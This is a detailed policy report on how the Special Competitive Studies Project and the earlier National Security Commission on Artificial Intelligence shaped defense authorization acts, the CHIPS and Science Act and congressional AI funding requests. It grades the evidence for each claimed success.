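# The Special Competitive Studies Project's influence on Congress, defense authorization acts and executive policy

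## From a federal commission to a private successor

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private nonprofit in Arlington, Virginia, that writes recommendations for the US government on artificial intelligence and other technologies central to the rivalry with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 with Yll Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and White House official. The two had just finished running the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal body, with Schmidt as chairman and Bajraktari as executive director. SCSP took over the commission's agenda and much of its staff. It has since pressed Congress and successive administrations for new offices, research money and changes in defense policy.

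Some of what NSCAI and SCSP recommended is now law, but it is harder to tell whether their recommendations were the reason. The overlap in people adds to the difficulty, because it is easy to credit SCSP with measures that Congress took from the commission. Congress created NSCAI and told it to report back, while SCSP was set up privately without a request from the government.

### The commission

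On March 20, 2018, Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a House bill to set up a commission on AI and national security, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto followed with their own bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), which Bill Sponsor dates to May 9. Neither bill passed on its own. The armed services committees instead put the idea into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which President Trump (2018) signed on August 13.

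Section 1051 of the act directed the commission to recommend to the President and Congress how the country should advance AI for its security and defense, a task that NSCAI's *Final Report* restates. The broad remit included foreign progress, private investment and the AI workforce as well as weapons.

Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services, intelligence and commerce committees chose one apiece. The secretary of defense chose two more and the secretary of commerce one. Senator Mark Warner first named Senator Martin Heinrich, then withdrew the choice and appointed Chris Darby, who ran the CIA-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel, Inside Defense reported. Executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also got seats. According to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future*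 (2019), the full list came out in January 2019, with Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair.

The lawmakers who would receive the recommendations had picked most of the people who wrote them. They also felt some ownership of the result. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the presiding member welcomed four commissioners from a body "created by this committee". The commission also had access that few outside groups get. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked federal agencies for lending civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides for working closely with the commission.

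NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of internal slides, lists the original deadlines as May 2019 for an interim report, August 2019 and August 2020 for annual reports, and October 2020 for the final report. Congress later allowed more time. The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021 and closed at the start of October.

Those slides are public because of a lawsuit. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires official advisory bodies to meet in the open. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts that NSCAI complied with neither until a court ordered it to open its meetings and records. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had brought the suit, and is not a neutral observer of the commission. Regardless, NSCAI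 was legally a public body, so the public could demand to see its work.

### The successor

Schmidt announced SCSP on October 5, 2021, days after the commission closed. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) presents it as a revival of the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project brought prominent people together, outside government, to work out how the United States should respond to the Cold War and to domestic problems. Kissinger endorsed the new version in the announcement. Bajraktari later told senators, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, that the founders had acted at Kissinger's urging and that SCSP was carrying forward NSCAI's "mission and work".

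Work joined the board, as did Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Thornberry had sponsored the defense bill that created the commission in 2018.

The staff moved across too. On the team page that SCSP publishes, the chief operating officer is NSCAI's former chief of staff and the legal director is its former general counsel. Two senior directors of government affairs had each been a director of legislative affairs at the commission. The chief of staff used to make sure that NSCAI obeyed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a duty that no longer exists in the new job. (The page also lists Ylber Bajraktari, the vice president for policy, whom readers should not confuse with Yll, the president, whose first name SCSP usually spells Ylli.)

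SCSP's *What We Do* extends the commission's work to technologies beyond AI and concerns beyond national security, and treats 2025 to 2030 as the years that will decide the contest. The staff run expert panels, publish reports and draft proposals, hold conferences in Washington and testify before Congress. One of the longer reports, "Vision for Competitiveness", came out in May 2024 and set out a technology and foreign policy strategy for the middle of the decade. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* treats it as a guide to fairly mainstream thinking in Washington.

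Schmidt's philanthropy funds SCSP. At its launch, SCSP described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another one, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Schmidt (2023) listed directorships at both in a disclosure form for a House hearing. The fund had assets of about $1.7 billion at the end of 2021. Its tax return for that year, The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), reports SCSP as one of the fund's own charitable activities, at a cost of $2,046,073 for a start-up period of a few months. Granted AI, a site that republishes foundation data, gives a cost of $13.4 million for what appears to be 2022, the first full year. The site does not date the figure, but the executive pay beside it matches 2022, and Intellispect, a similar site, ties the same description of the program to that tax year.

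Later spending is harder to follow. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* summarizes the fund's returns through 2024 without listing SCSP's costs separately. It shows that the fund paid Bajraktari $579,500 in 2022 and nothing in 2024, when Bajraktari still ran SCSP. Another Schmidt entity may have taken over part of the payroll. A directory entry from May 2026, Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, names a different parent, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation, so the legal description from 2021 may be out of date.

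SCSP lacks the commission's official standing. No statute sets its agenda, and no one in government has to receive its reports or reply to them. But it chooses its own questions and has no closing date. The open-meeting and public-records laws that bound the commission do not apply to a private foundation.

Tax law does constrain the project's lobbying. An ordinary American charity may spend a limited share of its budget on lobbying, but a private foundation effectively may not. Section 4945 of the tax code imposes a 20 percent tax on money a foundation spends trying to influence legislation, and a much higher tax if the foundation fails to correct the violation. On its 2021 return, the Schmidt fund answered "No" when asked whether it had spent anything to influence legislation.

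That answer is compatible with a good deal of contact with Congress. The rule exempts nonpartisan analysis, even when it reaches a firm conclusion, and technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, which can include testimony. The rule also covers only legislation, so it doesn't apply when a foundation urges the White House to issue an executive order.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act has separate rules for registering as a lobbyist. An organization with its own staff lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports once it spends more than about $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and at least one employee both makes repeated lobbying contacts and spends a fifth of their working time on lobbying. This law does count many contacts with executive officials, and it has no general exemption for charities. The "No" on the tax return therefore does not establish whether SCSP's government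 affairs staff meet the test or whether SCSP files reports.

### How a proposal gets into the defense bill

Much of this report concerns the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, while most other bills never become law. Each year the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write separate versions. The chair or the subcommittees circulate a draft, members amend it in committee, and the whole chamber then amends it again, often adding hundreds of amendments in bundles without debating each one. Negotiators from the two chambers then settle the differences and drop many provisions, so a provision in the House version, or even in both versions, is not yet law. Both chambers vote on the final text, and the President signs it. An outside group can propose language at any stage before the final text, and one friendly member or aide is enough to get it considered.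 Members can also add a stand-alone bill that has no prospects to the NDAA, as they did with the bills to create NSCAI.

The NDAA only *authorizes* programs, which means it permits them and sets a ceiling on what Congress may spend on them. The money comes from *appropriations*, separate bills that other committees write, and those committees may provide less than the ceiling or nothing at all. Congress can therefore authorize a recommended sum for AI research and never appropriate it. NSCAI received both authorization and money. Section 1051 authorized it, and Pentagon budget officials then transferred $10.0 million to it from 2019 defense appropriations in a memo that the Department of Defense (2020) released.

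### Grading the evidence

When a law resembles something that NSCAI or SCSP had recommended, the resemblance can mean several things. Three grades help to keep them apart.

The strongest is *credited adoption*, where a law's sponsor or an official text attributes the measure to the recommendation. The post of national cyber director is an example from a different commission. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cybersecurity, proposed the post in March 2020. Members of Congress who sat on the commission openly sponsored it as a Solarium idea, and the NDAA for fiscal 2021 created it.

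A *matching outcome* is a law or order that closely follows an earlier, specific recommendation, without any official statement of where it came from. Suppose SCSP publishes a plan for an office with five duties, and the next defense act creates an office with the same five. The match would probably not be a coincidence, but it would not by itself establish who influenced whom, because a congressional aide might have written the list first and shared it with SCSP.

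*General agreement* is even weaker evidence. NSCAI wanted federal money for chip factories in the United States, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided it. But chipmakers, the Commerce Department and leaders of both parties wanted the same thing, so the law is little evidence of any one group's influence.

A bill's sponsor has much more to gain from crediting a bipartisan commission than a billionaire's foundation, wherever the bill originated. The official record may therefore overstate NSCAI's influence and understate SCSP's.

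A list of successes means little without the total number of recommendations, and other bodies have reported both. The Solarium commission made 82 recommendations in its original report, and Congress required a yearly review of what became of them. The commission's private successor, CSC 2.0, has continued the reviews. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) sorts each recommendation into one of five grades, from "implemented" (a law, an executive order or some other definitive action) down to "significant barriers". It puts 35 percent in the top grade, 34 percent close to it and 17 percent on track.

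A year earlier the top figure had been 48 percent. The fall was from about 39 recommendations to 29, which Ma and Montgomery link to budget cuts, staff losses and gaps in agency leadership. An organization that counted only once, just after a good year in Congress, would have missed this decline. The first of the reviews, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *2021 Annual Report on Implementation* (2021), had already warned that implementation is different from success and that authorized policies still need appropriations.

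The House Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group on the Armed Services Committee, borrowed the Solarium method for its September 2020 report. Moulton and Banks (2022), who chaired the task force, counted 55 recommendations eighteen months later. Fourteen were fully or nearly fully in place, 34 were partly in place or under way, and seven had made no progress. This could fairly be reported as a quarter achieved, or as progress on 48 of 55, since a "significant effort to begin" counted as a start. Readers need the published scale to see that both descriptions fit the same result.

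These reviews have weaknesses. The people grading the recommendations had helped write them. Mark Montgomery, one of the graders, was Solarium's executive director and appears on SCSP's list of outside advisers. The scales also record only what happened to a proposal, not who caused it, so two bodies that recommended the same provision can each count it as a success.

NSCAI and SCSP have made their best-known claims in much looser terms. In a September 2021 tweet, which Winters reproduces, the commission said its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law. Bajraktari later told senators that Congress had passed "many" of the commission's legislative recommendations. These statements aren't comparable to the Solarium or Task Force reviews because they don't include a total, a list or a rule for what counts, and most bills never become law.

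## What Congress took from the commission: the defense acts and the CHIPS and Science Act

NSCAI made recommendations to Congress before it finished its final report. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in March of that year, just after the President's budget request, when Congress was starting on the defense bill for fiscal 2021. The commissioners said that holding their ideas back for another year would not serve the country.

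An appendix presented many of the recommendations as draft sections of a statute, with the section numbers left blank, so an aide who liked an idea could start by editing the text. The commission's staff described the text as mainly for the NDAA and deferred to members, their aides and Congress's lawyers on the final drafting. In October, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) also included about 20 pages of draft law with its 66 recommendations.

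The commission also had allies on the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled emerging technology. Its chairman, Representative Jim Langevin, and its senior Republican, Elise Stefanik, had both pushed to create the commission. The subcommittee held a hearing on the commission's proposals on September 17, 2020, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). By then each chamber had passed its own defense bill. While negotiators worked on the final text, the commission kept pressing Congress to keep provisions creating a new committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials and increasing support for AI research at universities, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*.

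### A worked example: the Joint AI Center

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread the use of AI across the military. Its director reported to the department's chief information officer, but NSCAI wanted the director to report to someone with more power over budgets and the armed services.

Under the commission's short draft section, the secretary of defense would have authority over the center and could delegate it only to the deputy secretary. The director would report directly to one of those two officials on AI policy, priorities, practices and resources. The draft had no end date.

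Section 232 of the fiscal 2021 act required the center's director to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority". AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full wording in *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). The requirement would expire after two years unless the deputy secretary decided to continue it and notified Congress. The section amended a 2018 law on military AI and also guaranteed the center access to data held by the armed services.

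The final act shares the commission's central idea but not its language, and the commission was not its only author. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* reported that the House subcommittee's draft already put the center under the deputy secretary and added an outside board to oversee it. The final act also had two provisions that were not in the commission's March draft: a board of advisors and, as Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) notes, authority for the director to buy up to $75 million of AI systems a year.

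The center's promotion is best graded as a strong matching outcome. In a March 2021 article on a panel with Langevin and Stefanik, Johnson, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, listed the promotion among the commission's recommendations in the act. But the *Conference Report Summary for the Fiscal Year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, apparently written by House Armed Services staff, lists the promotion separately from the items it attributes to the commission.

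In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reports to the deputy secretary.

### Nineteen recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act

Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 NDAA on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, later told the AI newsletter The Batch that the act contained 19 of the commission's recommendations (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021). All About Circuits, an engineering site, put the number at 17.

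Neither gives a full list. The House summary, the best official evidence, attributes nine provisions to the commission. Four more can be identified from Rigler's examples, press reports and the March draft. If the commission counted all 13, six of the 19 remain unidentified.

| What NSCAI asked for | What the fiscal 2021 act did | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| A joint Pentagon and intelligence steering committee on emerging technology | Allowed the Pentagon to create its own | Credited adoption |
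| A national microelectronics strategy | Changed the Pentagon's strategy for obtaining trusted chips | Credited adoption |
| Self-assessments of the expertise available for buying AI | Required the Pentagon to assess whether it could buy ethically developed AI | Credited adoption |
| AI training for human resources staff | Required training | Credited adoption |
| Unclassified workspaces for staff awaiting security clearances | Required guidance | Credited adoption |
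| Hiring based on samples of an applicant's work | Created a pilot program | Credited adoption |
| Online AI courses, with time off as a reward | Made self-directed training available | Credited adoption |
| Part-time research jobs for professors in three departments | Created a program in defense research | Credited adoption |
| More exchanges of staff with industry | Expanded the Pentagon's exchange programs | Credited adoption |
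| A higher reporting line for the Joint AI Center | Put it under the deputy secretary for two years | Matching outcome |
| A test of computational thinking for recruits | Included a measure on the subject | Matching outcome |
| A task force to plan the NAIRR, a shared pool of computing power and data | Created the task force | Matching outcome |
| Much more money for non-defense AI research | Authorized several billion dollars | General agreement |

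Even when the commission was credited, it did not always get what it asked for. The steering committee has the clearest paper trail. The commission's draft and section 236 of the act both refer to "organizational change, concept and capability development, and technology investments in emerging technologies", in the same order, so whoever wrote the section plainly worked from the commission's text. Under the draft, the committee would have existed automatically, with the second-ranking national intelligence official as one of three chairs. The commission lobbied for this joint version, but under the act the secretary of defense "may" create the committee, its named members all come from the Pentagon, and the section expired in October 2024.

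Most of the other credited items are small and involve guidance, training or pilot programs. The nine items do not include the commission's draft requirement that every service member and civilian employee of the Defense Department take AI training each year for five years. The provision for part-time jobs for professors also shrank, at least as the summary describes it. The draft covered laboratories at the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, each with at least ten posts in the first year.

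The nine still have some value. Few outside groups draft law on subjects as dull as hiring rules and security clearances, so the commission's part in them is easier to believe than its part in a popular cause. It may well have influenced these little-noticed provisions more than any others.

By contrast, NSCAI did not originate the National AI Initiative Act, though it supported the idea and may have helped it advance. The act, a separate division of the same defense act, set up a government-wide program to coordinate AI research and is the most prominent measure that people associate with the commission. Johnson's article includes it among the commission's successes. The House summary lists it separately, and a legal commentary on LexBlog describes it as building on earlier bills, including S. 1558, which Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced in May 2019, six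 months before the commission's first interim report. The House Science Committee's leaders had their own version in March 2020.

The commission had also asked Congress to immediately double funding for non-defense AI research to $2 billion, but the act only authorized large sums over several years.

Counts like these depend heavily on who does the counting. The same act carried proposals from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and House Armed Services Republicans' *FY21 NDAA* (2020) put the number at 17. A month later, the Office of Senator Angus King's *NDAA Enacts 25 Recommendations from the Bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2021) gave the Solarium co-chairs' count as 25. For NSCAI, the Republicans wrote only "many". A gap between 17 and 19 is therefore minor. The lack of an agreed total to compare the 19 against matters more. The October 2020 report alone added 66 recommendations,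 although it came late for that year's bill.

### Fiscal 2022, and the claim of 190 laws

The commission published its final report in March 2021, in time for the next defense bill. Yll Bajraktari said at an online event that month, according to Defense Daily, that the commission had about six months to promote its proposals and would concentrate on getting specific ones into the NDAA. Bajraktari distinguished "low-hanging fruit" from the big changes, which the White House and Congress would have to lead. Stefanik promised that "many of the final recommendations" would go into that year's bill.

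President Biden signed the fiscal 2022 act on December 27, 2021, nearly three months after the commission closed. Several provisions resemble its work. Section 232 let the Pentagon test shared data repositories for developing AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, and section 1531 called for a plan for the department's digital infrastructure. Both match the commission's October 2020 proposal for a network linking researchers to shared stores of data, trained models and software. Section 228 required courses on emerging technology for generals, admirals and senior civilians. The commission had repeatedly asked for better-trained leaders, but so had many others, and on this evidence alone the section seems to reflect general agreement more than the commission's influence.

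The *WIRED* article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) mentions two other ideas that were still pending late in the year: a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency and armed service, and formal assessments of privacy and civil liberties risks when AI systems involve Americans. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, objected in the same article to a "quasi-government body" with industry ties writing legislation at all. Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry, and that members of Congress and federal agencies had appointed them.

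That November, The Batch cited *WIRED* and directly afterward reported that the commission's recommendations were in "over 190 laws this year alone". The *WIRED* article does not include that figure and gives the commission's own count of 19.

The claim that 190 laws contained NSCAI recommendations also cannot be true, because at most 143 bills became law in 2021. The National Archives' *Final Listing for the First Session, 117th Congress* has 81 public laws for the whole 2021 session, and only 52 of them had passed by the end of October. They include the naming of post offices, a medal for the Capitol Police and a law about service dogs. The list omits bills that the previous Congress passed and that became law in January 2021, including the fiscal 2021 NDAA, but those add at most 62 to the total.

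The Batch may have confused laws with bills or provisions, or simply added a zero to 19.

A third figure is more plausible. In *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt, Northrop (2022) wrote that 54 pieces of legislation by the commission had become law by June 2022. If "pieces" means provisions, most of them could fit inside two very long defense acts; it can't sensibly mean 54 separate statutes. Northrop does not list them, so the figure is little more than a rough sign that fiscal 2022 added to the total.

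### Semiconductors: who asked first

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is by far the largest law that overlaps with the commission's agenda, but the dates count against the idea that NSCAI was behind it.

The commission's published requests on chips in March 2020 covered research and secure supply. They included $500 million for an electronics program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $50 million for the National Science Foundation. The commission also backed the Pentagon's existing request of $597 million for trusted microelectronics. Its funding table included no subsidy for building commercial chip factories.

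Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced that proposal in June 2020, and Representatives Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui introduced a companion bill. Their CHIPS for America Act offered a 40 percent tax credit for factories and equipment. The credit was refundable, so a company would receive the full amount even if it owed less in tax. The bill also included about $12 billion for research. In July the Senate voted 96 to 4 to add a version of the plan to the defense bill.

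The fiscal 2021 NDAA authorized new research programs and federal grants for chip factories, normally up to $3 billion per project. It contained no tax credit and appropriated no money for the grants. The House summary's list of NSCAI recommendations includes the Pentagon's supply strategy but not the factory grants.

Two months later, NSCAI's final report asked Congress for a 40 percent refundable credit and $12 billion for microelectronics research over five years. Both numbers had been in the Cornyn and Warner bill nine months earlier, so the commission was endorsing an existing plan. Because Warner had chosen one of the commissioners, the senators and the commission could have influenced each other before June 2020, but the senators' proposal came first in the public documents.

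President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. It finally funded the program from the 2021 defense act, providing $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research at the Commerce Department and $2 billion for the Pentagon. Its tax credit was 25 percent, the same rate as in a separate 2021 bill by Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Crapo. In July 2025 President Trump's tax law raised the credit to 35 percent for plants and equipment entering service after that year, but kept the requirement that construction start by the end of 2026. The rate is now closer to what NSCAI wanted, though the chip industry had also sought a higher one.

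The CHIPS and Science Act broadly did what the commission wanted, so it counts as general agreement, although it went further on direct spending than on the tax credit.

### SCSP and the debate of 2022

SCSP was ten months old when the act became law. In June 2022, Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that dependence on foreign chips endangered American security. But SCSP's first major report, "Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness", appeared in September, a month after the signing.

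While the House and Senate were still negotiating the bill, Northrop wrote that the commission's report had "heavily influenced" it. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that officials had paid unusual attention to the report. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council pointed to Schmidt's personal relationships with officials and congressional staff, which leave little public trace. These accounts are reasonable evidence that NSCAI helped persuade policymakers in Washington that China was a serious technological rival, but they don't show that SCSP influenced votes.

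Others shaped the CHIPS and Science Act far more directly. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act, the basis of the science half, in May 2020. It proposed a large technology directorate inside the NSF. NSCAI's final report later proposed a separate National Technology Foundation, but Congress chose the directorate. The Senate passed a combined package with $52 billion for chips in June 2021, four months before SCSP existed. Party leaders then had to settle the dispute over trade rules, taxes and the cost of the whole bill.

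The chip industry had money at stake and lobbied for the bill. A chip shortage had stopped production at car plants in 2021, which gave members of Congress a local reason to act. In June 2022 Intel postponed a groundbreaking ceremony for its planned factories in Ohio and blamed slow progress on the bill in Washington. The Senate passed the final bill 64 to 33 in late July, and the House passed it 243 to 187 the next day. A new foundation with no published chip plan of its own probably mattered little beside these pressures, though Schmidt's private conversations may have helped slightly.

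### The science half and its missing money

Congress appropriated the chip money in the CHIPS and Science Act itself, so manufacturers could count on it. It mostly authorized the science spending without appropriating it, and later appropriations have stayed well below the authorized amounts.

The act authorized $81 billion for the NSF over five years, with the annual amount rising from $11.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $18.9 billion in 2027. Congress provided about $9.9 billion in the first year. In fiscal 2024, when the ceiling was $15.6 billion, the agency received about $9.1 billion, less than the year before. Its budget stayed at roughly that level in 2025 and fell to $8.75 billion in 2026, about half of the $17.8 billion authorized. From fiscal 2023 through 2026, the NSF received about $37 billion of an authorized $62 billion.

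The act created regional technology hubs to spread new industries beyond the coasts and authorized up to $10 billion for them over five years. Congress gave them $500 million in the first annual spending law after the act.

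## What SCSP asked of Congress and what it got

Full funding for the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act was near the top of SCSP's list of requests. In autumn 2023 Yll Bajraktari asked a group of senators for $32 billion for AI research outside defense, starting with that funding. In June 2025 he told a House committee, under oath, that the country still needed to reach $32 billion.

These two appearances are the clearest public record of what SCSP wants from Congress. There is no obvious record of Bajraktari testifying again in 2026 or the months before. Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, has also testified before the House.

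### The Senate forum in 2023

Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine "AI Insight Forums" that fall. These were discussions that senators moderated, not hearings, and the invited guests did not take an oath. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Bajraktari was only one of them, but had better access than most. All four organizers had spoken at SCSP's technology summit the month before, as Bajraktari mentioned in the written statement.

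Much of the statement repeated proposals from the commission that had not yet been carried out. Bajraktari attributed the $32 billion and the NAIRR, the shared pool of computing power and data, to NSCAI. The commission's final report had also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. In SCSP's version, the Vice President would chair the council, which would write a national technology strategy. A separate Office of Global Competition Analysis would study long-term global trends and tell the council which technologies mattered most for security.

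Bajraktari also wanted a national commission on automation and jobs, guidelines for using AI in classrooms, and a higher cap on H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers. In the statement, he favored having existing agencies regulate AI sector by sector and concentrate on uses with large consequences for society. He said a central authority might later fill the gaps.

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024. They urged Congress to spend "at least $32 billion per year" on non-defense AI as soon as possible, and suggested emergency spending to cover the shortfall. They also backed the NAIRR and money for the unfunded CHIPS and Science programs.

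That is about as direct a response as SCSP could have hoped for, but it is a weak success. The senators credited the $32 billion to NSCAI's final report, not to SCSP, and their roadmap did not commit anyone to spend it. SCSP may have helped keep the figure under discussion after the commission closed. Some of Bajraktari's audience already supported the NAIRR. Heinrich, Young and Rounds had introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it permanently, in July 2023.

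### The House hearing in 2025

Bajraktari testified under oath on June 5, 2025, at a hearing on the government's use of AI. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with a long fight over a Democratic motion to subpoena Elon Musk about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Republicans blocked the motion by 21 votes to 19 before the witnesses spoke.

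Bajraktari argued that the advantage would go to the country that built the necessary infrastructure and used AI most widely across its society, which would not necessarily be the one with the best models. He compared AI to electricity and asked members to imagine that the United States had failed to embrace electricity a century ago and left the benefits to its competitors. In his view, America led in research but was slow to use the results because of bureaucratic inertia, old government computer systems and a workforce that knew too little about AI.

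The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. Bajraktari cited a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund, Chinese research spending that had tripled since 2012 to $500 billion, and China's share of more than 60 percent of the world's 5G base stations. These figures show heavy investment, but they don't measure how widely Chinese companies or agencies use AI, which the argument depends on.

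The requests fit the argument only in part. Bajraktari asked for five things:

- a technology competitiveness council in the White House, modeled on the approach to the space race
- $32 billion for non-defense AI research, and a law establishing the NAIRR
- a talent strategy, with no green card caps for the top scientists and engineers and more teaching about AI in schools
- an overhaul of federal procurement
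- stronger alliances in AI, 5G and cybersecurity

Procurement reform would speed up adoption most directly. The research money and the NAIRR would mainly help people invent things, where Bajraktari thought the country was already ahead. The oral statement did not repeat the 2023 advice on regulation.

Another witness, Bhavin Shah, gave a better example of slow adoption. His company, Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for office workers, had spent three and a half years and more than $8.5 million preparing for FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud software.

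Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School whom the Democrats had invited, warned instead about DOGE. He said its staff were copying huge government databases, running them through AI and offering them to private companies. He told members to assume that foreign adversaries now had the data too and could use it to blackmail officials or their families.

Schneier also argued that keeping agencies' records separate had been a form of protection. Tax, health and personnel records were kept in different places under different rules, so nobody could easily combine them. Using AI to reason across all of them gives the government much more power over individuals and gives an intruder much more to steal. If an adversary inserts false records into the data, the AI will make bad decisions however good the model is.

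Schneier was attacking DOGE, not SCSP, and Bajraktari's oral statement had not called for agencies to pool their records. But the objection still matters for Bajraktari's case, because security checks cause some of the delay that looks like inertia. Shah's $8.5 million paid for one such check. A serious plan for faster adoption has to say which checks are worth the time and money, and Bajraktari's five-minute statement was too short to do that.

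Bajraktari's most awkward moment came when Stephen Lynch, the senior Democrat present, said the administration had just canceled $325 million in grants for science and math education and asked whether that would help the country's efforts on AI. Bajraktari instead talked about AI in Chinese schools and how "an Einstein AI agentic application" would benefit American children. Lynch interrupted to say that learning math and science would probably help too. SCSP wants more spending on research and talent, so it had an obvious reason to criticize the cuts, but it also needs the administration that made them to listen to it.

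The committee's leaders already supported faster adoption of AI in government. Representative Nancy Mace, who presided, had called for it before any witness spoke, and had reintroduced a bill on AI training for federal employees that day. The House Oversight Committee's press release, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Bajraktari in support of this position.

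### Requests and results

The NAIRR is the specific request that has come closest to becoming law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it in law. The table shows the status of the main requests.

| Request | When Bajraktari made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research | 2023 and 2025 | Senate working group endorsed it in May 2024; Congress has not provided it |
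| A permanent NAIRR | 2023 and 2025 | CREATE AI Act cleared a House committee in June 2026 |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | 2023 and 2025 | Still unmet in June 2025, with no sign of a law creating it since |
| Office of Global Competition Analysis | 2023 | Senators introduced bills in 2022 and 2023; neither became law |
| More skilled immigration | 2023 (H-1B visas) and 2025 (green cards) | No apparent increase in either cap |
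| More teaching about AI | 2023 and 2025 | Two bills cleared a House committee in June 2026 |
| Procurement reform | 2025 | Some changes in the fiscal 2026 defense act; more bills pending in the House |

Most of the 2025 requests were carried over from 2023 because Congress had not acted on them, though the wording changed a little. In 2023 Bajraktari asked Congress to "establish and fund" the NAIRR. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version in January 2024, so the 2025 request was to put the NAIRR into law. Even if the CREATE AI Act passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

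Congress is much further from providing the $32 billion. The commission had wanted funding to double every year from about $1 billion until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Bajraktari's oral statement shortened this to "doubling" the budget to $32 billion over time, which makes it sound as if Congress were already providing half that amount. The NSF's entire budget, for all fields of science, was about $9 billion in 2025.

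On immigration, policy has moved away from SCSP. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions.

Judging by the published dates, Senators Mark Warner, Michael Bennet and Ben Sasse proposed the Office of Global Competition Analysis before SCSP did. They announced a bill to create it on June 9, 2022 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness*, 2022), three months before SCSP released its first report on September 12 (Special Competitive Studies Project, press release, 2022). The senators and SCSP's staff could, however, have talked before June.

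Bennet and Warner tried again in June 2023, with Todd Young in place of Sasse. The new bill went to the Commerce Committee on its first day, and Congress Docket's *Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023), an unofficial tracker, shows no action after that. Government Executive's *Senate duo advocates for a new federal office* (2024) reported that Bennet and Young were still arguing for the bill the following January. The bill expired with that Congress, and Bajraktari left the office out of the 2025 oral statement.

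Procurement looks more like a success, but SCSP's request was so broad that almost any reform would fit it. The fiscal 2026 defense act made it easier for the Pentagon to buy ordinary commercial products and services through a process once reserved for "innovative" ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. In February 2026 the House Oversight Committee approved nine bills on federal technology and purchasing, according to its *Markup Wrap Up* (2026).

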